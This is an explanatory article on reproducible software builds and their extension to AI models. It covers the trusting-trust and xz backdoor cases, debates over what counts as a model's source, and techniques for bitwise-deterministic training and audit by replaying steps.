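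The first step serves as a control. Wheeler found that it often fails without any attack, because organisations haven't recorded everything they need to rebuild the executable. It would also have exposed Thompson's own attack. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* relates that Thompson's compromised compiler grew by one byte each time another group at Bell Labs recompiled it. The group noticed and experimented until the hidden code stopped copying itself. Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what it was. A more careful attacker would avoid this bug, and the compromised compiler would pass the first step.

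The test assumes that the suspect compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that $T$ contains nothing that would affect the result. $T$ can be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the result. The defender chooses $T$, possibly long after the attack, so an attacker would have to compromise every compiler the defender might pick. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate attack.

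A compiler that passes may still be harmful, and someone has to read its source to find out. Passing means that people can learn what the compiler does from its source, which is far easier to read than its executable.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Wheeler's test still needs a second compiler that the defender has reason to trust. Another approach, called bootstrapping, starts from an executable small enough for a person to inspect in full and builds everything else from source. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes the sequence. The first program can do little more than build a minimal assembler, which translates very simple instructions into machine code. That assembler builds a more capable one, and so on until there is a modern C compiler. The developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, have reduced the starting program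 to 357 bytes.

Developers can combine the two methods. GNU Mes is a small C compiler designed for bootstrapping. Its developers built it on three Linux distributions, each with a different major version of GCC, and got identical executables. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of the test by anyone but himself, but said it added only limited confidence, because the three systems shared much of their software and all used a version of GCC.

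In early 2026, Laurent Huberdeau presented a C compiler called pnut that needs only human-readable source files and a standard Unix shell (a program that runs typed commands). This removes the need for a special starting executable, but someone still has to trust the shell, which is also an executable.

All of these programs also run on a processor. Thompson warned that an attack at that level would be almost impossible to detect, and Wheeler notes that comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

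### What a rebuild would have caught in xz

If the source contains a mistake, such as the shop's 5-second limit, or a fault that someone added on purpose, a reproducible build repeats it and the hashes still match.

In 2024 an attacker came close to getting such a fault into a large share of the world's servers. xz is a compression program included in most versions of Linux. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began contributing to it in 2021 and gradually gained the trust of its unpaid maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

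Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor a few weeks later while investigating why logins had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he explained that the attacker had split it in two. Most of the code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, a separate download that the maintainer had prepared for Linux distributions.

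Whether a rebuild would have revealed the backdoor depends on what the checker treats as the source. If Debian and an outsider both start from the release archive, both get the backdoor and their hashes match. Lins and colleagues write that a reproducible build from a compromised archive "does not help". A matching rebuild would still have narrowed the search, because Freund at first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's package, and the match would have pointed to the source instead.

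A checker can build a clean program from the repository and compare it with the one built from the archive. Malka tried this on NixOS, another Linux distribution. The two results were identical at first because the backdoor targeted other distributions and stayed inactive on NixOS. Malka then changed a setting so that the backdoor would activate, and the affected library was 48 kilobytes larger than the clean one. The method therefore catches a changed archive only if the change affects the program built in the checker's environment.

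Malka argues that comparing the archive directly with the repository doesn't work well, because maintainers often have good reasons to add files to an archive, such as manuals and ready-made build scripts. The developers of the PostgreSQL database solve the problem by making the archive reproducible, so that anyone can generate it from the repository. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that important server software depended on in 2024, and found that only 10 came directly from an archive generated automatically from the repository.

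If Jia Tan had also put the activating script in the repository, neither comparison would have revealed anything. Someone would have had to notice the script while reading the code, or the build would have had to block it. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes blocking this kind of attack by preventing the part of the build that compiles the program from opening test files.

Rebuilding is much better suited to detecting attacks on the build itself, such as the one on SolarWinds, whose network software is widely used. Malware on the company's build system inserted a backdoor while the software was being compiled. A clean rebuild from the company's source would have given a different result, but only someone with access to that source could have done it.

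The xz backdoor remained in some stored images after it was removed from the source. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that in August 2025, researchers at the security company Binarly found it in a dozen old Debian images that were still available for download. Debian's team declined to remove the images because it regarded them as historical records.

### Checking the origin and recovering a lost file

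The operator's first guarantee from a successful rebuild is that the artifact (the finished file) matches its declared inputs. Arko and Asad's Kettle, described in the May report by Reproducible Builds, offers another way to get this guarantee. It runs a build inside a protected area of a processor, which signs a record of the inputs and the output. This avoids repeating the build, which would be an advantage if the build were as expensive as training a large AI model, but it requires trusting the processor's manufacturer.

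Only a rebuild can give the second guarantee, that the operator can make the artifact again if every copy is lost. As Traugott and Brown had found, this guarantee weakens with time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps published since 2018. F-Droid, the app store that distributes them, had confirmed that each version was reproducible when it came out. The researchers could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so about 78% of all the versions could still be reproduced exactly. Three quarters of the build failures happened because required software was no longer available.

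Operators therefore need to store a build's inputs as well as its source. Malka could test the backdoored version of xz only because NixOS had kept a copy of the release archive after it was removed from the project's site. An image of the finished system is also worth keeping, because an operator can restore it even when the rebuild fails.

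## What would count as the source of an AI model?

Outsiders can check a Debian package because everyone agrees that its source is the files its programmers wrote, plus a list of the software that turns them into a program. There is no such agreement for AI models. Most of what goes into a language model is text written by people outside the developer's organization, some of which the developer isn't allowed to share, and part of the rest comes from other models.

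### What a full rebuild needs

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines how a trained model behaves: the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software, the hardware and the resulting weights. With only the code, the data or the weights, an outsider can't reconstruct the model, or even check that the published weights came from the published procedure. The random numbers are a separate item because a seed alone may not fix them. Developers spread a large run over many machines, whose timing can affect which numbers each part of the run receives.

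Post-training adds more inputs. To teach a model which answers people prefer, a developer may pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict their choices, and use its scores in reinforcement learning. Other training needs an environment for the model to practise in, such as a code repository with tests or a website. Earlier models may write example answers or grade new ones.

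| Input | Can a developer store it? | What makes it vanish or change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, in order | Yes, if the law allows | Deletion requests, licences, dead links |
| Code and settings | Yes, easily | Changes made by hand during the run that nobody recorded |
| Seeds and random draws | The seed, yes. The draws, only if the code fixes or records them | A different number of machines |
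| Software versions | Yes, for example as a container image | Vendors withdraw old versions, or new hardware can't run them |
| Hardware | Only a description of it | Chips wear out, and manufacturers replace them |
| Human ratings | The ratings, yes. The raters' judgement, no | Deletion requests. New raters may choose differently |
| Reward models | Yes, as weights | The developer deletes them, or an outside supplier retires them |
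| Reinforcement-learning environments | Yes, if self-contained | Live websites change, and outside services close |
| Outputs of earlier models | Yes, as text | Suppliers' terms restrict their use. Nobody can produce more once the model is retired |

Training data is the most difficult part. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, sorts training data into four kinds by what the law permits. Anyone may copy and pass on open data. Others can inspect public data only while it stays online, so a list of web addresses becomes less useful as links die. The third kind is for sale. A developer can't share the fourth, for instance because it contains personal information.

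Sharing training data is easy for Oba and colleagues because their corpus has a licence that permits redistribution with attribution. They can let others regenerate the data behind any training step, or hand it over directly. A medical model is at the other extreme. The Initiative suggests that a hospital could use a detailed description of the original data to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That might produce a similar model, but nobody could use it to check the original bit for bit.

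A developer can also lose training data that it never meant to share. If it deletes someone's records at their request, it can no longer rebuild the old model exactly. The old weights still contain whatever the model learned from those records.

### When one of the inputs is a model

A model card, the short document published with a model, can identify the training data precisely and still leave out where the data came from. *100k gn1e 3 Qwen3 8B*, the card of what appears to be a further-trained version of the open model Qwen3, gives a 40-character version identifier for each training dataset. The names of two datasets suggest that GLM 4.6 and Kimi K2, models from other companies, generated the text in them. The identifiers specify that text exactly but not the instructions or settings used to generate it, and the card's "Model description" section contains only "More information needed".

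Whether a developer needs to keep an earlier model depends on what it used the model for. If the model wrote training examples, the saved text is enough to repeat the run. If it graded answers during reinforcement learning, the saved grades cover only the answers from the first run. A rerun that differs even slightly will produce new answers, and the developer will need the same model to grade them. It won't have that model if another company owned it and has since retired it.

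A developer may not be free to publish saved training text that was generated by a commercial model. *For Approval*, a request to approve a new licence for AI models, mentions that suppliers of commercial models include terms purporting to restrict what customers do with the outputs.

The earlier model also had inputs, which may have included a still earlier model. Let $D_n$ be everything that goes into model $M_n$ apart from other models, and let $T$ be training. If each model helps to train the next, then

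$$M_3 = T(D_3, M_2) = T(D_3, T(D_2, M_1))$$

and so on back to the first. A developer who wants to account for $M_3$ has two choices. One is to record every link in the chain. The other is to pick a model, store it, and declare it a trusted seed whose own origin nobody will check.

Guix made the second choice for compilers, but its seed is a 357-byte program that a person can read in full. Nobody can read a model that way, as Hatta points out about a model with a trillion weights. Hatta concludes that the only available audit is to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed output. A seed model could pass on a hidden behavior, as Thompson's compiler did, and its users would have to rely on tests and its developer's reputation. The chain may also include models that nobody listed, because people post chatbots' answers on the web and developers collect web text. To avoid this, a developer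 would have to use text from before chatbots became common.

### The definition that leaves out the data

The Open Source Initiative requires the source code of ordinary software to be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". People can also use that form to inspect and rebuild the program, so one rule covers all three uses. For an AI model, the form that is easiest to modify may be useless for inspecting or rebuilding it.

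The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) notes. To meet it, a developer must release the model's weights and the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it, including the settings. The developer must also release what the Initiative calls data information, a description of all the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can find or buy whatever is available. The definition lists intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer's final state only as examples of what a developer might include.

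The Initiative defends this by arguing that training data is not source code, because people write the Linux kernel line by line but a model acquires its abilities during training, often in ways nobody can explain. Volunteers who analyzed existing systems for the Initiative also judged the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a model than the data. The Initiative wanted the definition to cover fields such as medicine, where developers can't legally share data, and expected that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It acknowledges that the definition doesn't require full reproducibility. When volunteers tested the definition, models such as Pythia and OLMo passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

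According to Hatta, critics including the Software Freedom Conservancy object that an equivalent dataset is not the original one, and that the definition therefore doesn't ensure that anyone can reproduce how the developer built the system. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved, says that the definition "did not gain support", and suggests that it is probably better to measure the openness of each component separately.

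### Grading releases by their parts

*The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (LF AI & Data, Linux Foundation, 2024) lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. A Class III release has the model's architecture, its final weights, test results, and documents about the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I, the most complete, adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints with the optimizer's state.

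Even for Class I, the specification offers only "reproduction of a similar model", because it doesn't require everything needed for an exact rebuild. A developer may link to raw datasets instead of providing copies if it also releases the code that processes them, but the links can stop working. None of the 17 components is a description of the hardware. The specification recommends but doesn't require giving the versions of software libraries. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a May 2026 presentation of a tool for grading models, listed the whole component of supporting libraries and tools as optional.

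Few developers release this much, and published code may differ from the code that made the model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses a scoring rule under which "the released code does not need to match the code used internally". That rule suits someone who wants to learn how to train a model, but code that differs from the original can't confirm where the published weights came from.

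### Debian tries to decide

Debian needed to decide what counts as a model's source because its Free Software Guidelines require source for everything in "main", its core collection. In April 2025, the developer Mo Zhou asked for a vote of all Debian developers in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). Under Zhou's proposal, a model with a free licence could not enter main without its original training data and training program. Eight developers seconded it, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025).

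Zhou predicted that "nearly no existing AI model that is useful enough" could enter main under the rule, according to Debian's copy of the proposal's appendix. The appendix adds that users could still download models elsewhere, and that Debian's volunteers would not have to copy packages of 10 gigabytes or more to thousands of servers.

The rule might also have affected software that Debian already distributed. GNU Backgammon, in Debian since 2001, chooses its moves with a neural network. Pappacoda (2025) recalls in *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* that for more than 20 years nobody cared where the network's weights came from. A reply in the discussion of Zhou's proposal quotes the developer Stefano Zacchiroli's findings that the training program and the data both apparently still existed, but that the data had no declared licence. Another message, *Non-LLM example where we do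 not in practice use original training data* (2025), says that main seems to contain plenty of models trained on non-free data.

In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, geofft (2025) raised two questions that the proposal left open. The first was whether the data would have to be in Debian's own archive or only somewhere public. The second was whether Debian would have to exclude a model from main if it runs without CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its chips, but needs CUDA for training. Debian can't put a program that depends on CUDA in main.

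### The case for treating the weights as source

The most developed opposing view came from Sam Hartman, another Debian developer. In *A Different Take on AI*, from February 2025, Hartman had written that Debian usually accepts as source whatever form a program's developers work on when they modify it. Hartman's *Proposal Alternative* applied this to models. Because training is expensive, developers who want to change a model often train the existing weights further, and Hartman doubted that they would go back to the original data even if they had it. On this view, people have what free software is supposed to give them if they receive the weights under a free licence and can modify them in practice.

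Aigars Mahinovs had made a similar argument. A compiled program is hard to change, so programmers edit the source and compile it again, but a company can train a general model further on its own documents without seeing the original data. Mahinovs imagined a developer on a desert island, who would be better off with the weights than without them. He also described a maintainer who uses years of experience to choose good settings in a program's menus. The program saves those settings as a binary file that has no separate source. The maintainer can't ship the experience behind the file, just as a developer may be unable to ship training data.

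Hartman did not want to accept every set of weights. The alternative proposal offered three acceptable forms:

- the original training data;
- a base model together with the data for any fine-tuning, especially if users can swap in a different base model;
- in some cases, a model and the tools for training it further, if its own developers modify it that way.

A release would not count as source if the developer kept private a form that was better for making changes. For example, if a company trained each new version from its stored data and published only the weights, the weights would not count.

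Russ Allbery disagreed. In a reply to Mahinovs, Allbery (2025) compared further training to using a software library. Almost nobody needs to change the standard C library, but Debian ships its source because sometimes somebody does. Being better off with something than with nothing is true of all proprietary software, Allbery added, and the binary settings file is different because a person made it directly. Hartman rejected the comparison with a library, because full fine-tuning modifies the weights themselves. Hartman thought it was more like programming in Smalltalk, where people change a live system and save the whole of it. (An operator who saves a much-patched server as an image does the same.)

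In another message, Allbery gave a broader reason to require training data. Source should show people how a program was made, and weights don't reveal how people chose or labelled the data. Companies could also plant a back door in a model, or a bias towards their own products. Such tampering would be hard to find in the training data, but much harder to find in the weights alone. Allbery would require the data even when the developer had not kept it, but conceded that Debian doesn't know how to store or distribute so much.

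Zacchiroli (2025) took a position between the two in the same discussion. He agreed that most changes to large models will start from the weights, but argued that only someone with the full dataset and the training pipeline can make the most general changes.

Hartman better describes how people usually modify large models, but his test does not address how to verify one. Someone who has only the weights can't check how the developer made them, remake them if every copy is lost, or remove a suspect document from pretraining to see what difference it makes. Hartman's argument also depends on the cost of retraining, and he calls the original data "a great option" where full retraining is practical.

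Whether rebuilding a model is practical depends on its size. *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (January 2025), a message from someone packaging a program that runs language models, said that rebuilding even relatively trivial ones would take dozens of hours on graphics processors. That November, Pappacoda suggested that small models might be within Debian's reach, because a project called llm.c had quickly trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. But the original dataset was 40 gigabytes and Debian's largest package is 1 gigabyte, so for small models, storing the data can be a bigger obstacle than training.

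Debian never voted on the question. Zhou withdrew the proposal on May 8, 2025, in an announcement quoted in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025). Zhou explained that the community was "underprepared to vote", that people with other views had had too little time to write alternatives, and that a vote without those alternatives would be less convincing. Hartman withdrew the alternative the same day in *Withdrawing my option* (2025), although it had too few seconders to be on the ballot.

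A suggestion that Debian adopt the Open Source AI Definition went no further. One reply pointed out that people who objected to that definition had already published rival ones. In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on whether contributors may use AI in their work. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) keeps the existing licensing rules and doesn't define the source of a model.

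### Hatta's seven requirements

Hatta wants to replace the argument about licences with a technical test. Licences that require people to pass on source code worked, Hatta argues, because anyone could turn that source into the program. For models, even a Class I release doesn't ensure that repeating the training will produce identical weights. Hatta therefore proposes reproducible builds for AI. The requirements for these builds are meant for future systems that can improve or copy themselves, but Hatta thinks the first five can also be applied to existing systems, with increasing effort.

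| Requirement | What the developer has to provide | Do current releases meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Complete inputs | The exact data, processing code, settings, starting weights or seed, optimizer states, and a verifiable description of software and hardware | Partly. A few open releases provide most of it |
| R2. Deterministic training | The same bits from the same inputs, or a stated tolerance and a statistical test | Not as a rule. There are demonstrations on smaller models |
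| R3. Fixed software and hardware | Disclosed, specific hardware, or software that removes the differences between machines | Partly. Some developers name their chips |
| R4. Outside attestation | Independent parties who repeat the training, or at least run the model, and publish hashes | Not yet. Hatta suggests who might do it |
| R5. Log of self-improvement | A signed log of each change a system makes to itself, with the checkpoints and data it produced | No. Checkpoints from each stage are a small part of this |
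| R6. Recursive verifiability | Proof that a system which changes its own training code remains reproducible | No. Hatta calls it a research target |
| R7. Affordable cost | Demands that match the size of the model | Only for small models |

Three recent open releases differ most on R1. Liu and colleagues published the proportions of different datasets in Instella-MoE's data mixtures, but R1 requires the exact text. *Apertus 1.5* goes further with its fixed dataset versions. Oba and colleagues come closest, because they released their training states with the order of the data and the configuration of every run in their paper. Being able to resume a run does not guarantee identical bits, which R2 requires.

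For R2, Hatta cites work that made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a related result for a model with 1.7 billion weights, in which the training software and the software that generated the model's answers gave bit-for-bit identical results.

R7 mainly qualifies the other six. Hatta writes that at 2026 prices, most organisations couldn't reasonably be asked to reproduce a model with a trillion weights. Hatta would start with small, specialised models and accept outsiders repeating only parts of a run.

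The checkpoints that Oba and colleagues released would suit such partial checks. An outsider could load one saved state, train for the next 40 billion tokens and compare the result with the next saved state. That is 2% of the work in a run of 2 trillion tokens. But if someone had tampered with just one of the 50 intervals, an outsider who repeated five at random would have only a 10% chance of including it. The comparison would also require either bit-identical results or an agreed tolerance.

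### Signatures, parts lists and legal duties

Developers already attach several kinds of record to models, the simplest of which is a signature. A tool from OpenSSF's model-signing project, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, computes hashes of a model's files and signs the list of hashes. Users can then confirm that they have the files the developer signed. The shop's compromised golden image would also have passed this check if the shop had signed it after the break-in.

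Under SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, the service that builds a file signs a build attestation, which records what it built, with which settings and from which inputs. For a training run, the attestation could contain hashes of the data, the code and the starting checkpoint. Anyone repeating the run could then check that they have the same inputs, provided someone has kept them. But the service only has to make a best effort to list every dependency, so a valid attestation may leave some out.

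An AI bill of materials is a parts list that software can read. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record a model's datasets and settings. LF AI & Data accepts such a format for the configuration file that accompanies a release under its framework. The file has separate fields for the model that the developer modified and for treatments such as fine-tuning. Its description of the release has no dedicated field for models that wrote or graded the training data, so the file can omit the dependence that the Qwen3 card only implies.

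Receipts for generated text could fill part of this gap. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes software that runs a model reproducibly and issues a receipt linking the model, prompt and settings to the output. The receipt covers one use of the model and doesn't show how the model was trained. But if a developer kept receipts for training text written by an earlier model, others could confirm which model wrote it, as long as they could still run that model.

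Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI lists what the documentation must cover, including the model's design, the training methods, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not every document.

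Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from keeping technical documentation, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research centre, asks in its slides which licences qualify. Hatta reports growing interest in using reproducibility to decide which models deserve the exemption. For now, a company can meet its documentation duties under Article 53 and still be unable to train its model again, because the article doesn't require it to keep the data, the graders or a working copy of the software.

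## Can a training run be repeated exactly?

A developer that keeps its entire training recipe and runs it again on the same kind of chips will usually still get different weights, because computers round their sums and don't always add numbers in the same order.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so almost every operation has to round its result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough to survive the rounding:

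$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 100 \qquad\qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 101$$

Three digits is close to the precision developers use in training. The common training format bf16 keeps eight significant bits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits.

Every training step contains a vast number of sums, and parallel hardware adds their terms in different orders. An ordinary processor may add up a long list from end to end. A GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train most large models, splits the list among thousands of lanes and combines their subtotals in a pattern specific to that chip, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026). The same thing happens between chips, because each GPU in a large run works on different text and network software adds up their results. One GPU may compute $((a+b)+c)+d$, while two GPUs sharing the work compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$.

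The order can change even when nobody has changed the recipe. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual causes, based on their work on model training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A software library may pick a different version of an operation, or the network software may add the GPUs' results along a different route. ByteDance's engineers once spent three days tracing a mismatch to the layout of the network.

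Some differences between runs come from faults in the code or hardware. In badly written code, two parallel threads may update the same number at once, so the result depends on which finishes first. A chip can also miscalculate without reporting an error. Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines that did this, all of which had passed their manufacturers' health checks.

A difference in the last digit of one number spreads to later calculations. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* by running a model with 30 billion weights twice on the same text. In one run, they changed one number in the input to the first layer by the smallest possible amount. On the tokens that followed, the model's probabilities differed between the runs 69 to 91% as much as they do between two separate programs running the same model. During training, such differences also get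 into the weights, which every later step starts from.

### The same machine or any machine

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two goals that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as an Nvidia GPU and an Apple laptop. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software offers only determinism.

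The vocabulary is not settled. Chipmaker AMD's guide *Determinism and reproducibility* calls a run "reproducible" if it follows the same course when the seed, settings, hardware and software are all the same. It describes reproducibility as requiring few resources and treats bitwise determinism as a separate goal.

Determinism is enough for a developer who wants to repeat last week's run on the same cluster. It doesn't help an outsider with different chips, and it won't help the developer in ten years if the old chips have worn out and the new ones add numbers in a different order.

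### Open-1B

In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn presented Open-1B, a base model with 1.61 billion weights that they had trained on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer and compare the hashes. Gensyn's business is verifiable computation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that outsiders can check a training run.

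Repeating a training run exactly on different machines requires removing every source of variation between them. The RepOps library adds the terms of each sum in one fixed order on all hardware, even where a chip would be faster with another order.

RepOps also specifies how chips combine multiplication with addition. Many chips can compute $a \times b + c$ in a single fused operation that rounds once, or in two operations that each round. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and computes $1.05 \times 1.05 + 0.003$. The product is 1.1025. A fused operation adds 0.003 to get 1.1055 and rounds to 1.11. Separate operations round the product to 1.10 first, then add 0.003 and round to 1.10 again. The method normally depends on the compiler, so RepOps always uses separate operations.

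Division can also give different results on different hardware. To take an average, an ordinary processor divides by the number of items, while Nvidia's software multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last digit. RepOps avoids this by multiplying by the same stored reciprocal on all hardware.

Machines differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero. Floating point can store these numbers only with reduced precision, and they are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero on every machine, because a library that has to give the same bits everywhere is limited to what the least capable machine can do.

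The same seed gives different random numbers on different hardware, because each platform has its own generator. Even on one GPU, the number a lane receives can depend on how the chip divides the work. RepOps computes the random number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so the result doesn't depend on which lane computes it or when.

The order of the data also had to be independent of the cluster. Ordinary data-loading software gives each GPU its own share of the files and its own random generator, so changing the number of GPUs changes which texts the model sees together. Donaghy and colleagues instead used the seed to define one stream of numbered passages, each 4,097 tokens long. GPU $r$ in a group of $R$ takes passage $m$ if

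$$m \bmod R = r$$

With 48 GPUs numbered from 0, passage 30 goes to GPU 30. With 24 GPUs it goes to GPU 6, but the model still trains on it in the same step. Mainstream tools are starting to support this. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that keeps each step's batch identical when the number of GPUs changes.

### Replaying one step on one device

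In the main part of the run, each step used 1,152 passages, spread over six machines with eight GPUs each. To replay a step, a single device takes the place of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the weights and the optimizer's state from before the step.
2. It processes the six small batches that GPU 0 handled and adds up their gradients (the slopes that tell the optimizer how to change each weight).
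3. It does the same for GPUs 1 to 7, adding each result to a running total in that order. This gives the total for the first machine.
4. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the totals in the same pairs as the cluster did: $((n_1+n_2)+(n_3+n_4))+(n_5+n_6)$.
5. It updates the weights, computes the hash and compares it with the published one.

Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, so the team completed it in seven segments, each starting from the latest checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and the team used the hashes of those steps to validate each restart.

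At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, a single H100 GPU like those in their cluster would need about 15 minutes to replay one step and about two years and five months to replay all 80,957. They therefore propose that many auditors each check a few steps. Since the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, checking a step just before the next checkpoint would presumably require replaying nearly 100 steps, which would take about a day.

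A complete audit would establish that the published data and code produced the published weights. An undisclosed document in the training data would show up as a mismatch in the weights. The audit would reproduce any biases or errors in the disclosed data, just as a reproducible build repeats a mistake in its source. Auditors also depend on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library. Using it to check Gensyn's model is a little like checking a compiler with itself, and a second implementation of the same arithmetic would strengthen the evidence.

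### What exactness cost Gensyn

Training took 29.5 days on six machines with eight H100 GPUs each, including 1.7 days for failures and other engineering problems. Donaghy and colleagues then measured the speed of several versions of the same training run, in tokens per second:

| Version | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, bf16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
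| RepOps, 8-bit integers | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers, with a hash for every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

RepOps was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six machines. At its measured speed, PyTorch would have finished the 400 billion tokens in about four days.

In some ways, the factor of five understates how much slower RepOps is. The released run also computed a hash at every step, which raises the factor to 6.7 on six machines. RepOps did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers, which are faster than the bf16 that PyTorch used. With both in bf16, RepOps was almost nine times slower on six machines and twelve times slower on one. The gap narrowed with more machines partly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a faster network, it might not narrow as much.

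Some of this extra time should be avoidable. The hashing was slow because the program copied data from the GPU to the main processor, and the team plans to compute the hashes on the GPU instead. Adding the results in a fixed order took 1.6 times as long as the standard method on four machines but 3.5 times as long on six, because the pairing works best when the number of machines is a power of two.

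Because of the expense, Donaghy and colleagues could also pretrain Open-1B on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B scored 31.9. Few developers would accept a run five times as long so that outsiders could check it, especially for a model that already takes months to train.

### Repeating a run on the same hardware

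Determinism is much easier to achieve on fixed hardware, and developers have their own reasons to want it. Zhou and colleagues cite Google's account of building the training system for its PaLM models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bitwise identical results. This required tight control of all the hardware and software, which they say is rare elsewhere, and a single library upgrade can break this reproducibility.

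The OpGuard system uses determinism to find bugs. In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days switching settings and replacing parts of the code, without success. The cause was a fault in one operation that occasionally corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. The faulty run and a correct one had exactly the same training error at step 3,080, and at step 3,081 they differed by 0.00001. Engineers who look only at error curves can easily dismiss such a small difference as noise.

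OpGuard runs the suspect job and a reference job from the same checkpoint and finds the first operation at which their numbers differ. This works only if correct runs match, so it fixes the harmless causes of variation:

- the seeds and the order of the data;
- the versions of mathematical operations that software libraries choose;
- the route and order in which GPUs add up their results;
- everything in the checkpoint that affects later steps.

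OpGuard does not control the timing of parallel work. Zhou and colleagues regard any change in the result caused by timing as a bug that OpGuard should expose.

ByteDance has used OpGuard on jobs with up to 512 chips, where it helped diagnose 20 faults in live training. The case that the experts had failed to solve took about 15 minutes. Jobs take 1.25 to 1.95 times as long in OpGuard's two debugging modes because it records a fingerprint at each operation. Zhou and colleagues describe the determinism settings themselves as lightweight but don't give a separate figure. They provide strong evidence that large production jobs can be made to match from a shared checkpoint up to the first fault, but they don't report repeating a whole training run.

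NVIDIA's engineers published the post "Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core" on October 6, 2026. Zhu and colleagues cite it for one of several systems that make repeated runs of a single configuration identical. Megatron Core is widely used training software, so deterministic training no longer requires a system built for one company, as Google's was.

### Checking a hired trainer

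A customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model may want to check that the company did the work. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system for this in *REPLAYAUDIT*. The company saves a full checkpoint every few steps and commits to its records with hashes. Only after that does the auditor choose which steps to replay, so the company can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

The method depends on exact repetition. If the auditor allowed small differences, a dishonest company could hide a series of small changes within the tolerance. Xia and colleagues replayed 900 steps on a model with 7 billion weights, 900 on one with 8 billion and 300 on one with 14 billion, and all 2,100 matched bit for bit. The auditor needs the same type of chip, the same software and full checkpoints that record the state of the random-number generator and the learning-rate schedule.

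These results cover LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all 14 billion weights would be a harder test because it would involve larger sums spread over more GPUs.

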